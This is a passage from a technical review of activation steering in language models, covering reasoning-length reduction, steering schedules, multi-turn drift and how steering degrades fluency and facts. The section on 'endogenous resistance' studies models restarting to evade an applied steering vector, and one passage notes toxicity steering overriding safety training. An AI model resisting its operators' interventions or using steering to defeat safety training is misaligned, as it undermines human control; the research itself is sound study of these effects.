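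Reasoning models often interrupt a solution to check it, with paragraphs that open with words such as "Wait". To reduce this, VERS uses a pair of trained models. One describes an activation in words, and the other turns a description back into an activation. At points where the model is about to doubt its work, the description usually ends with a prediction of what comes next. VERS replaces that prediction with one in which the solution simply continues, converts both versions back into activations, and takes the difference. Averaging over 35 such points in one solution gives a vector $N$ of length one, which VERS adds at paragraph breaks:

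$$h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert N$$

At $\alpha = 1$, the vector added by steering is as long as the activation. At this strength, Qwen3 1.7B used 45.8% fewer tokens on the GSM8K test, while its accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points.

A preliminary experiment tested single edits at a strength of 0.25 in 200 correct solutions. It used two paragraph breaks from each solution, one before an ordinary paragraph and one before a paragraph beginning with "Wait". After an edit at one of these breaks, the model wrote 60 more tokens. The table shows the share of continuations whose next paragraph opened with doubt.

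| Added at the break | Before an ordinary paragraph | Before "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Edit predicting doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Edit predicting continuation | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random vector of the same length | 6.5% | 94.1% |

The doubt edit quadrupled the rate of doubt when applied once at an ordinary paragraph break. But when VERS built a fixed vector from doubt edits and added it at paragraph breaks throughout the response, the number of doubtful paragraphs hardly changed. At three strengths, the average change per response was between −1.1 and +1.3, from about 28, and every interval included zero. The single-break test was therefore a poor guide to repeated steering. This may be partly because the two tests used different vectors. The single-break test made a new edit for each break, while the fixed vector came from breaks where the model was already about to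 express doubt and the edit had less to change.

A separate test checked whether the continuation vector's effect wears off. It used 120 mathematics problems, most of them school-level, and a similar vector built from 297 solutions. The vector was added at a strength of 1 at every paragraph break, about 36 times in an average response.

| Position of paragraph | Opening with doubt, unsteered | Opening with doubt, steered | Random vector |
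|---|---|---|---|
| 1st–5th | 16.0% | 0.0% | 16.2% |
| 6th–10th | 41.8% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
| 11th–15th | 39.0% | 0.3% | 41.5% |
| 16th–20th | 40.7% | 0.0% | 42.9% |
| 21st–30th | 41.6% | 0.5% | 43.0% |
| 31st–50th | 46.8% | 0.0% | 43.1% |

Steering removed 99% to 100% of the detected doubt at every position, so the effect did not fade. Repetition did not increase over the steered responses, and paragraph length stayed about the same, so there was no sign of growing damage. However, this test couldn't show whether the effect on doubt grew stronger, because almost no doubt was left after the first push. A weaker vector would leave more doubt for later pushes to remove. In the main experiments, repeated steering at a strength of 0.25 removed 52% of doubtful paragraphs, while the single continuation edit at that strength lowered the rate before "Wait" by only about a quarter. We would expect this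 difference if repeated pushes reinforced each other, but the two experiments used different vectors, questions and breaks, and shorter responses account for part of the 52%.

The doubt count also misses checks written in other languages or without a doubt marker, because it only searches for 13 English words and phrases in a paragraph's first sentence. When steered at full strength on hard competition problems, the 1.7-billion-parameter model switched into Chinese in 37% of its responses. In one example without steering, where the researchers instead blocked the English doubt words, the model continued to check its answer, but in Chinese. The 120 problems in the position test were much easier, so the 37% figure may not apply to them. Still, the near-total removal of doubt markers doesn't prove that the model stopped checking its work.

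### How much of this passes through the cache

The VERS replay of 789 responses to hard questions compared the probability of each of their 1.93 million tokens with and without the pushes. About 1% of the tokens came right after a steered break, and the pushes typically multiplied their probabilities by a factor of several hundred. For the other tokens, which steering could affect only through the cache, the median ratio of steered to unsteered probability was 1.00, and 99.1% of probabilities changed by less than 20%.

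Each push in VERS therefore works mainly by changing the next token. This would explain why the effect was as strong at the 50th paragraph as at the first, since each paragraph break gets a new push and the effect of one push doesn't have to last until the next.

The cache effect may still matter more than the 99.1% suggests. The remaining 0.9% amounts to about 17,000 tokens, or 22 per response, and a different choice at any of them could change the rest of the solution. Also, when the model is nearly certain of a token, changing its logit has little effect on its probability. For example, lowering the logit of a 99% token by 1 leaves it at 97%, well inside the 20% band. Many tokens in a mathematical solution are close to certain, so a comparison of logits could have shown a larger effect.

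This result also can't be applied to steering at every token. Paragraph breaks make up only a few per cent of the tokens in these responses, so most of the model's attention probably goes to unsteered positions. In the rough model above, $s$ would then be small and the cache would add very little. Under continuous steering, $s$ approaches 1 as the response grows. An experimenter could test that case by replaying continuously steered responses and removing the direct push at one token at a time, leaving the earlier cache entries unchanged.

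Reversing the vector gives the clearest sign of a feedback loop through the text. Subtracting $N$ encourages doubt, and each doubtful paragraph tends to lead to more text, which has more breaks where $N$ is subtracted again.

| Strength of reversed vector | Extra doubtful paragraphs per response | Increase in length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 24.5 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 50.9 | 73% |
| 1 | 194.6 | 230% |

Doubling the strength from 0.25 to 0.5 doubled the extra doubt, but doubling the strength again to 1 nearly quadrupled it. This understates the effect, because 55% of responses at full strength hit the length limit. A strong push could have a disproportionate effect without any loop, so the figures don't prove that the loop caused the jump. Pushing in the other direction shortens the text and leaves fewer tokens to steer, which may be one reason VERS remained stable at a strength of 1.

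### How the text comes to carry the vector

When an unsteered model reads text written under continuous steering, its activations can shift towards the steering vector. Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026), in *LLM Self-Recognition*, found this while looking for a way to mark a model's text so that they could tell which version of the model had written it. They gave each version its own random vector, with 99.7% of its entries set to zero, and added it at a middle layer at every generated token. They then fed the text to the same model without steering and recorded the activations at that layer.

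On average, these activations pointed towards the vector that had been active during writing. Their alignment with other random vectors was around zero or negative. When Llama 3.1 8B continued news articles under one of two vectors, a majority vote across tokens, based on which vector each token's activation was closer to, identified the right one for 84.6% of texts. A small trained network identified it for 99.1% of texts, and for 89.3% after another model had paraphrased them, so the trace doesn't depend entirely on the exact wording.

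This is direct evidence that the effect of steering accumulates through the text. As explained above, the activation at the steering layer just before the vector is added is the one an unsteered model would compute from the same prompt and response. If text written under the vector makes an unsteered model's activations lean towards that vector, the steered model's activations already have the same lean at that point, and adding the vector increases it.

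The trace was also easier to detect at later positions. For the first few tokens, the trained network did little better than chance at identifying which vector had been active, whether there were 2 or 20 to choose from. Its accuracy then rose with position until it nearly matched that of the majority vote, and the alignment between the activations and the vector rose similarly.

A steering vector can be easier to identify from later tokens even if steering affects every token equally. A later token's activation draws on more of the preceding text, as Ardoin and colleagues point out, so it contains more evidence about the vector. For example, suppose a detector's readings under two vectors differ by only a tenth of a standard deviation at each token, and the readings are independent. The detector would identify the right vector 52% of the time from one token's reading, 69% from the average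 of 100 readings, and 84% from the average of 400.

An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by giving the detector 50 tokens from the beginning of a response and, separately, 50 tokens from the end. If the later passage were still easier to identify, steering would have changed the later text more. Readers may not notice such a trace. Ardoin and colleagues chose random vectors to avoid pushing towards any particular behaviour, and found no obvious peculiarities in the texts. A detector's success is therefore weak evidence of how an LLM judge would grade the response.

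### Starting strong and fading out

If pushes accumulate, an obvious remedy is to make the later ones weaker. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language Model Steering*, used the following schedule for mathematics problems, where $t$ counts generated tokens from zero:

$$\alpha_t = \alpha\left(\frac{1}{1+\omega t}\right)^{k}$$

The strength starts at $\alpha$. A larger $\omega$ makes the decline begin sooner, and a larger $k$ makes it steeper. Xie's ablation, a test that varies one setting at a time, used $\alpha = 400$ and $\omega = 0.5$ and found the best results with $k$ at 3 or 4. The formula then gives these strengths:

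| Token | $k = 3$ | $k = 4$ |
|---|---|---|
| $t = 0$ | 400 | 400 |
| $t = 1$ | 119 | 79 |
| $t = 2$ | 50 | 25 |
| $t = 4$ | 15 | 5 |
| $t = 8$ | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Sum over an unlimited response | 647 | 527 |
| Share of the sum at the first token | 62% | 76% |

In practice this is close to brief steering, although the model technically receives a push at every token. With $k = 3$, the first five tokens receive 94% of the total push. A constant strength of 400 would reach the same total in less than two tokens. Xie also rescales each steered activation to its original length, so a very strong push mostly replaces the activation's direction.

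The vector was a single feature from a sparse autoencoder, chosen because it was active in prompts with worked reasoning. Adding it to Gemma 2 2B at a constant strength of 600 made the model write "Since Since Since". At a constant strength of 200, the model kept some accuracy but did worse than with the decaying schedule. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K. A response counted as correct if the right number appeared anywhere in it.

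| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.8% | 22.4% |
| Decaying steering | 18.9% | 52.2% |
| One word added to the prompt | 18.4% ("Since") | 51.6% ("to") |
| Eight worked examples in the prompt | 27.3% | 69.7% |

In both models, adding one word to the prompt worked almost as well as steering. This suggests that strong early steering mainly determines the opening word, after which the model continues as it would have anyway. The schedule avoided the repetition because it stopped steering once the opening was in place. These results don't show that fading steering is better when each token needs to be steered separately.

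Xie applied constant steering to the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B on formatting tasks, where the requirement covers the whole response. With the mean-difference vector, 95.6% of responses were entirely in lower case, although the prompt didn't ask for it. A written instruction produced 80.0%. The autoencoder features reached 91% to 92% on the same task at a constant strength of 200, so constant steering at that strength doesn't always cause a breakdown. Xie didn't test decaying steering on this task, and once a response has begun in lower case, the text already generated may keep the rest in lower case.

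### Steering only when the model needs it

*Right Token, Right Time* chooses which tokens to steer based on what the model is writing, rather than on a schedule fixed in advance. Eshraghi and colleagues limit the share of tokens that can be steered, and steer those where the model is furthest from the target behaviour. This worked much better than choosing tokens at random.

Their equation for persistence also shows why feedback is useful when nobody knows how long an effect lasts. If a share $r$ of tokens receives a push of size $g$, and a fraction $\phi$ of any deviation carries over to the next token, the level eventually rises by

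$$\frac{r\,g}{1-\phi}$$

If $g = 1$, steering at every token would raise the level to 10 on a prompt where $\phi$ is 0.9 and to 20 on one where $\phi$ is 0.95. Steering 40% of tokens would bring the first prompt to a target of 4, but the second to 8. A rule that steers only when the level is below 4 would settle at about 20% of tokens on the second prompt, without anyone having to measure $\phi$.

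Feedback helps only if the measurement identifies the right moments. VERS was designed to preserve useful checks, those that correct a wrong answer. At each paragraph break, a linear probe estimated whether a useful check was about to start. On unsteered solutions, the probe scored a break before a useful check higher than one of the other breaks 84% of the time. When the probe predicted a useful check during generation, VERS skipped steering at that break and the next three.

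On 400 of the harder problems from the MATH dataset, the feedback rule saved 20.1% of tokens, while skipping the same share of breaks at random saved 29.5%. The rule's accuracy was also 1 point lower, though the interval for the difference ran from −2.7 to +0.6. The rule may have done worse because the probe learned from solutions written without steering. Once steering has changed the text and the cache, the activations the probe reads may no longer mean what they meant in training.

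Changing when steering began made much less difference. In a test on 200 questions, VERS reduced token use by 48.6% when steering could start at the first paragraph break, 51.5% when it was delayed until token 256, and 44.2% when it was delayed until token 1,024. Delay mattered far more for the short, direct answers in He and colleagues' experiments. A long solution has many points where the model either checks its work or moves on, so steering that starts late can still affect most of them.

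## How models drift back or correct themselves during steering

A steered model can return to its usual behaviour while the experimenter is still adding the vector. It may do so abruptly, by writing that it made a mistake and starting again, or gradually, over several replies.

### Restarts in the middle of a response

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models off topic and counted how often the models returned to the question. They gave five models 38 everyday questions, such as how to calculate a probability or organise a closet. For each response, they chose a sparse-autoencoder feature for an unrelated topic and added its direction at one layer for every generated token. They left out abstract features because drift towards a tone of voice is harder to recognise than drift towards a topic such as Hawaiian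 tourism.

They also set a separate strength for each feature, aiming for an average grade of 30 out of 100 on the model's first attempt. Unsteered answers averaged about 90. An LLM judge divided each response into attempts and graded each one on how well it answered the question and avoided the steered topic. A new attempt began only where the model explicitly started over, with words such as "Wait, that's not right". A response counted as a successful self-correction if its last attempt scored higher than its first.

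In one example, Llama 3.3 70B had to explain probability while the steering vector pushed it towards the topic of body positions. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and went on to explain probability. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75, though the second still contained a stray reference to a law of optics.

Of 4,877 steered responses from this model, 7.4% contained a restart, and about half of those (3.8% of all responses) were successful self-corrections. Successful self-corrections made up less than 1% of responses from each of the other four models (Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B). Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained a restart.

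These rates don't include cases where a model returns to the topic without saying so. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second judge that looked for gradual recovery, but the responses it rated 8 or more out of 10 averaged only 3.3 when a human graded them. How often models recover silently is therefore unknown.

Llama 3.3 70B may stand out because of its size, but the models also differ in family, training and steering layer. The researchers steered Llama 3.3 70B about 41% of the way through its layers and the others between 48% and 62%. Steering earlier leaves more layers that could counteract it, and the researchers chose the early layer partly because it gave clearer self-corrections.

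Self-correction was most common at strengths slightly below the calibrated one. Weaker steering leaves little to correct, and stronger steering makes the text too repetitive for a proper restart. But in the test that varied strength, restarts peaked at about six of roughly 226 responses (2.7%), too few to locate the peak precisely.

Adding an instruction to stop and return to the topic whenever the response strayed raised Llama 3.3 70B's restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7%, but the share of restarts that helped stayed near half. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on written examples of self-correction also produced more restarts without raising their success rate.

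### The features associated with self-correction

To find features that might be involved, the researchers took Llama 3.3 70B's unsteered answers and shuffled them among the questions. They found 26 features whose activity differed between correct and mismatched pairs. Holding these at zero during steering reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% of responses and successful self-corrections from 3.8% to 2.8%, or from about 185 responses to 137. First attempts scored about the same as before. Zeroing random features with similar activity didn't reduce self-correction.

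The 26 features therefore contribute to self-correction, but nearly three-quarters of it remains without them. In a repeat of the test on 20 new questions, zeroing the features reduced successful self-corrections from 5.0% to 3.8% of responses, a difference of only three responses out of about 240 in each condition.

They also recorded the features token by token in 146 successful self-corrections. Their baseline was 50 responses that answered the question correctly the first time.

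| Text | Mean activity of the features | Relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Responses correct at the first attempt | 0.0027 | 1.0 |
| Off-topic text before the correction | 0.0119 | 4.4 |
| On-topic text after the correction | 0.0058 | 2.1 |

Activity began to fall as the restart approached. The researchers chose a second group of features by searching feature labels for words such as "apologize" and "mistake". Activity in this group rose before the restart and peaked shortly after it.

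The 4.4-fold increase in the first group's activity is less surprising because the researchers picked features that distinguish matching answers from mismatched ones, so we would expect their activity to change in off-topic text. The group is also mixed, which makes it harder to interpret as a detector of off-topic text. Only about half of the features were clearly more active on mismatched answers, and zeroing those that tended to be more active on matching answers also reduced self-correction.

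A more informative baseline would be steered responses that went off topic and never recovered. If the features are just as active in those responses, they reflect the mismatch between question and answer but don't determine whether the model restarts. The raised activity after a correction could come from continuing resistance, from the off-topic passage that remains in the context, or from the steering vector, which is still being applied.

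### Reacting to the text or resisting the vector

McKenzie and colleagues tested whether the off-topic words alone could cause a restart. They gave an unsteered copy of Llama 3.3 70B the first 500 to 2,000 characters of a steered, off-topic response and let it continue. This separates the effect of the words from the effect of the altered cache.

The unsteered copy restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the passage, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. On the same questions, the steered model restarted in 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of those restarts improved the answer. This comparison exaggerates the difference in restart rates because the researchers used only questions that had produced long off-topic passages, which excludes early corrections. Still, the unsteered rates are close to or above the 7.4% in the main experiment. A model can therefore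 restart without a mechanism that detects the vector, and steering seems to make recovery harder.

The vector is still applied at every token after the restart, so it is less clear what keeps the response on topic. For 447 successful self-corrections, the researchers used a simpler relevance judge to compare three kinds of steered text. Steered text with no preceding passage scored 8.7. Steered text that continued an on-topic passage, written without steering and the same length as the corrected text, scored 30.4. The corrected text scored 54.5. Ordinary on-topic context thus accounts for about half of the gain.

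The other half could come from active resistance, but there are simpler explanations. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that a sentence that names the mistake and repeats the question may be better context than a generic on-topic passage. The comparison also favours the corrected text, because they selected responses whose last attempt was better than the first, while the other two conditions used fresh text that might turn out well or badly. A fairer test would cut each response just after the restart, generate several new steered continuations and score them all. For now, the evidence fits an ordinary reaction to text that doesn't answer the question at least as well as a dedicated defence against steering.

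### One response with three verdicts

Self-correction is awkward for any test that looks at only part of a response or reduces it to one number. Suppose that a user asks how to repot a houseplant, the vector pushes towards sailing, and the model writes this invented response:

> Sailors check the wind before leaving harbour, then hoist the mainsail and head for open water. Wait, you asked about repotting a plant, which needs a steadier hand than any tiller. Choose a slightly larger pot. Loosen the roots, fill the gaps with fresh compost and water the plant well.

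If steering raised the probability of "Sailors" as the first token from almost zero to 70%, a next-token test would record a very strong effect. A judge who grades each paragraph of the response from 0 to 10 for sailing might give 9, 3 and 0. The average is 4, a moderate effect, but the last paragraph shows no effect. A response that mentioned sailing a little in every paragraph could also average 4, so only scores by position would show that this response moved away from sailing.

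### How instructions fade over a conversation

Written instructions can lose their influence too, usually more gradually. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation). At each round they replaced one chatbot's message with a test question, and a short program checked whether the other still followed its instruction, for example by replying in French. Across 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B Chat followed its own instruction less as the rounds went on and began to adopt its partner's.

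They hypothesised that declining attention to the system prompt was the cause. In one attention head of Llama 2 7B, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed almost level within each reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If they are right, brief steering at a prompt token could fade in the same way. Continuous steering should be less vulnerable because it doesn't depend only on attention to earlier tokens.

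Drift also depends on the subject of the conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked unsteered models' activations in conversations with a simulated user. The activations moved furthest from the usual assistant persona in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, and only slightly during help with coding or writing. A vector that keeps working through a long coding session might therefore meet stronger opposing drift in other kinds of conversation.

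### Steering over several turns

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test steering in conversations and partly support the prediction about continuous steering. *DIAL* (2026) compared a trained method that steers at every token with an instruction given once, in the first of ten turns. At turn 10, steering scored 0.75 overall and the instruction scored 0.25. The steered concept's score still fell, from 1.13 at turn 2 to 0.69 at turn 10. Over turns 2 to 10, it was 0.65 lower than when the model received the same requests in separate conversations, so the earlier conversation contributed to the weakening.

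Falling scores can have different causes. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) ran 20-turn conversations with Qwen3 8B and asked a judge whether each reply contained the target concept and whether it was fluent. Their own method, CCS, takes the steering vector and removes directions along which unrelated concepts also vary. The table compares the first three turns with the last three.

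| Method | Concept present | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |
| CAA | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| CCS | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |

The replies drifted away from the subject with the system prompt but stayed fluent. With CAA, the concept was as common at the end as at the start, but the replies became repetitive. The final column shows a decline in both cases, although the model drifted back to its usual behaviour only with the system prompt. The results cover 30 conversations per method. The researchers chose the steering settings on the first turn, which may have favoured strengths too high for a long conversation.

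In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast when they steered models between opposing values over ten turns. A second model played the user and pushed towards one of the values. After each turn, the researchers reprocessed the conversation without the vector and used a linear probe to measure which value the model leaned towards. In one test on Llama 3.1 8B, both the steering and the user pushed towards power, although the unsteered model leaned towards universalism, or concern for others. With a system prompt, the model moved towards power for three or four turns, then reversed and leaned towards universalism again by turn 7. With CAA, it also drifted back somewhat after the early turns, but without a lasting reversal.

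The CAA replies in that test stayed fairly coherent. When the researchers steered the same model towards universalism, many replies got stuck in loops. A steady probe score on looping text is poor evidence of stable behaviour. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) also reports heavy repetition, within and between turns, when a fixed vector was added uniformly. Steering only the tokens whose activations fell on the wrong side of a threshold caused much less repetition and maintained the target behaviour.

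Comparing later turns with the first can also exaggerate how much steering has faded. Liscio and colleagues used a system prompt to push Qwen3 14B towards self-direction while the user pushed towards security. The model's score fell from 2.10 at the first turn to between 0.1 and 0.4 from the second turn on. Over the ten turns it fell by 1.96, but with the same user and no steering it fell by 1.18, so more than half of the drop might have happened anyway. To measure how much of a steering effect remains at turn 10, researchers need to compare turn 10 of the steered conversation with turn 10 of an unsteered one.

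Brief steering has had less testing over several turns. Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo (2025), in *From Passive to Persuasive*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards empathy in some turns but not others. They argue that the effect carries forward after steering stops, because replies steered only at first got the highest human ratings for naturalness in the multi-turn test. However, each multi-turn condition had between 10 and 38 rated items, and none of the differences between conditions was statistically significant. About 78% of replies were positive in tone whether the model was steered throughout or not at all, so on that measure steering had no effect to carry forward.

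## How steering damages fluency and accuracy over a long response

A steering vector strong enough to change what a model writes can also damage the text. The model may repeat itself, go off topic, contradict an earlier sentence or state something false. A next-token test can't detect these faults, because repetition and contradiction involve different parts of a text, an invented fact usually takes several words, and a change of topic takes at least a phrase.

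Suppose steering raises the probability of "happy" from 2% to 60% when a model completes "Today I feel". A next-token test would record a clear success. But if steering also gives "happy" a 60% probability at each of the next two positions, the response soon becomes "happy happy happy". Two-option questions reveal even less, because they are scored only on the tokens for the two answers.

### Steered summaries of chats, news and papers

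Summaries are a useful test because a grader can check them against the original. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered summaries of messenger-style chats (SAMSum, limit 50 tokens), news articles (NEWTS, limit 150 tokens) and scientific papers (arXiv, limit 300 tokens). They used 13 models with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters and mean-difference vectors for topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity, at strengths from −5 to 5.

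Topic, sentiment and readability moved in the intended direction. Toxicity hardly changed until the steering strength reached about 2, and by then the text often repeated swear words over and over. Braun and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which the vector could overcome only by pushing the activations far outside their normal range.

They also had an LLM judge grade 250 summaries at each steering strength, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives its grades for readability steering, where positive strengths push towards simpler language. Distinct-2 is the number of different pairs of adjacent words divided by the total number of pairs, so lower values mean more repetition.

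| Strength | Simplicity | Fluency | Faithfulness to source | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| −1 | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

Simplicity is the same at steering strengths of 0.5 and 1.5, but fluency falls from 0.99 to 0.69. A researcher who measured only simplicity would have no reason to prefer the lower strength. The safe range of strengths also depends on the property being steered. In Llama 3.1 8B, similarity to human-written summaries was stable between −1.5 and 1.5 for sentiment, but dropped substantially above 1 for toxicity.

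Factual errors tended to appear before the text broke down into repetition. In one example, the unsteered Llama 3.2 1B wrote that the airline Finnair had faced criticism on social media after the loss of flight MH17 over Ukraine. When steered towards positive sentiment at a strength of 1.5, it wrote that Finnair "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers". The same summary stated that the airline didn't fly over Ukraine, and later that it had continued to fly there. A sentiment classifier would probably count this as a success, since most of the sentences are cheerful and grammatical.

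The researchers counted contradictions of the source in 25 news summaries per setting. At a strength of −1.5, sentiment steering raised the count from 4 to 10 in the 1-billion-parameter model and from 1 to 3 in the 8-billion-parameter one. Readability steering raised it from 4 to 7 and from 1 to 2. The samples are small, but it makes sense that sentiment steering would cause more errors, because a model can simplify bad news without changing the facts but may have to invent some to make it sound good.

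Prompting had little effect on quality but gave weaker control than steering in small models. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, Llama 3.2 1B's news summaries averaged −0.08 with a neutral prompt and 0.27 with a prompt for positive sentiment. Steering gave 0.20 at a strength of 1 and 0.79 at a strength of 2. In larger models, the two methods were about equally strong.

Combining steering with a matching prompt gave the strongest control. In Gemma 3 12B, a strength of 0.5 with a matching prompt moved sentiment about as far as a strength of 1.5 without one. The combination damaged text more than steering alone at the same strength, but it needed less steering for the same effect. A fair comparison therefore compares the methods at equal effect rather than equal strength. Toxicity steering with a matching prompt still damaged summaries severely at strengths of 1.5 and above.

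### Why repetitive text can have low perplexity

Researchers often use perplexity as an automatic measure of fluency. A language model reads the finished text and gives each token a probability, and the perplexity of a text of $T$ tokens is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right)$$

Lower values mean the text was easier to predict. But text stuck in a loop is very easy to predict, because once a phrase has appeared several times in a row, a language model usually assigns a high probability to it appearing again.

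For example, suppose a normal 200-token paragraph has a typical probability of 0.2 per token, which gives a perplexity of 5. A second response starts the same way but falls into a loop after 20 tokens, and each token in the loop has a probability of 0.95. Its perplexity is about 1.2, so it scores far better than the normal paragraph. A response of unrelated words would have a high perplexity. As steering strength increases, perplexity could therefore rise while the text becomes disordered, then fall when it starts to loop.

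Distinct-2 detects the loop, because the phrase "the positive and", written four times, contains 11 pairs of adjacent words but only three different ones, for a score of 0.27. The score also falls as good text gets longer, because common pairs such as "of the" recur, so researchers should compare passages of equal length. Simple language lowers it too, because it uses fewer different words. Neither measure would detect the false claim that Finnair received praise, because the claim is fluent, predictable and not repetitive.

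### What theory predicts as strength rises

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derive the effects of strength in a simplified language model. Each concept is a separate set of tokens, each context belongs to a single concept, and the model has learned the training probabilities perfectly. For each token $z$, they define the log-odds $M(z)$ as its average log-probability in the contexts that show the target concept, minus its average in the contrasting ones. Adding the mean-difference vector at strength $\alpha$ then changes the token's logit by $\alpha M(z)$, apart from a constant that the softmax cancels. If $p_0$ is the probability without steering, the steered probability is

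$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p_0(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p_0(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

Differentiating the logarithm gives

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\log p_\alpha(z) = M(z) - \sum_{z'} p_\alpha(z')M(z')$$

As steering strength increases, a token gains probability as long as its log-odds are above the current average. But that average also rises, because probability moves towards tokens with high log-odds. The probability of most tokens therefore peaks and then falls, and only tokens with the highest log-odds keep gaining. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that tokens outside the target concept peak before tokens inside it.

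Here is an invented example with a three-word vocabulary. The words "joyful", "happy" and "table" have log-odds of 2, 1 and 0.

| Strength | "joyful" | "happy" | "table" | Both joy words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% | 89% | 11% |
| 1 | 6% | 22% | 72% | 28% |
| 2 | 25% | 34% | 41% | 59% |
| 3 | 58% | 29% | 13% | 87% |
| 5 | 93% | 6% | 0.4% | 99.6% |

The total probability of the joy words follows an S-shaped curve, as the theory predicts for the target concept. Increasing the strength from 3 to 5 raises this total by only 13 percentage points, but it puts nearly all the probability on "joyful". If the same probabilities applied at every position, the chance that two neighbouring words were both "joyful" would rise from 34% to 87%. A next-token test would show an improvement even though the paragraph would become unreadable.

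The theory also covers cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that a model gives to ordinary text (perplexity is its exponential). For one context, the increase caused by steering is

$$\Delta\mathrm{CE}(\alpha) = \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\alpha M}\big] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}[M] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\,\mathrm{Var}(M)$$

where the averages use the unsteered probabilities. Expanding the logarithm produces a term $\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[M]$, which cancels the one subtracted, so the first remaining term is the square. Small strengths therefore do very little harm, but doubling a small strength quadruples it. This is harm to the prediction of text that someone else wrote, so it has the same limits as any other measurement under teacher forcing.

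At large strengths, real models depart from the quadratic because they rescale their activations before computing logits. When the added vector is much longer than everything else in the residual stream, the rescaled activations depend almost entirely on its direction. The logits then approach fixed values that don't depend on the prompt, and cross-entropy levels off. A flat curve at high strength therefore doesn't show that the damage is under control.

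Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on 12 concepts and 11 models of up to 8 billion parameters. Cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text followed the predicted U shape when steering strength was near zero and levelled off at large strengths. The probabilities of individual tokens rose and fell as expected, and when steering towards joy at very high strength, the most probable next tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". However, the tokens that dominated were generally not those with the most extreme log-odds unless the researchers steered at the last layer.

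The prediction for concepts in generated text held only partly. The researchers sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every steering strength, and an LLM judge decided whether each completion contained the concept. The S-shaped curve appeared more often than not, but was less clean for harder concepts such as lying and for steering at early layers. Sometimes punctuation became the most probable output, and the concept disappeared for a range of strengths. In Gemma 3 1B, the curve for "evil" rose, dipped and rose again. The first rise came largely from the judge wrongly accepting words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil, and a stricter judge prompt removed most of it.

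The usual prompt also told the judge to accept any word linked to the concept, even in a nonsensical sentence, so a list of joyful words could score highly. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis*, Gao and colleagues instead had their judge label each output as normal, related to the concept, or corrupted. The share of outputs showing the concept generally rose to a peak and then fell, while the share of corrupted outputs kept rising. The two papers' curves may differ at high steering strength mainly because only the first judge counted nonsense as a success. Klerings and colleagues also excluded broken outputs from their success rates for tense and aspect.

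### How the steered positions change the usable strength

A steering strength that works at one token may ruin the text when used at every token. Gao and colleagues steered two models at four sets of token positions, each with its own range of strengths. The table shows the upper end of each range.

| Positions steered | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
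| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |

They chose these values by looking for the lowest strength at which most outputs began to break down. The values are rounded settings that made the experiments comparable, not measured limits. They apply to mean-difference vectors at the layers tested.

The gap between steering one prompt token and steering all of them is still large enough to matter, and it fits Zhu and Zhu's formula for the strength at which one push matches many. The formula doesn't explain why steering every output token had the same upper setting as steering only the last prompt token. One possible reason is that the outputs had at most 32 tokens. Repeated pushes at a strength of 50 had little time to build up, and a loop that takes 100 tokens to develop could not appear. Continuous steering of 500-token answers will therefore probably need a lower strength than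 the table suggests.

Gao and colleagues also tested which part of the vector causes the damage. For each prompt, they computed a reference direction by comparing the model's activations with and without an instruction to express the concept. They split the steering vector into a part along this direction and a part at right angles to it, then shrank the second part in steps. As it shrank, outputs stayed coherent at higher steering strengths, but it also took more strength to make the concept appear. This part therefore both disrupts the text and helps produce the concept, and shrinking it weakens both effects.

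### Keeping attention on the important tokens

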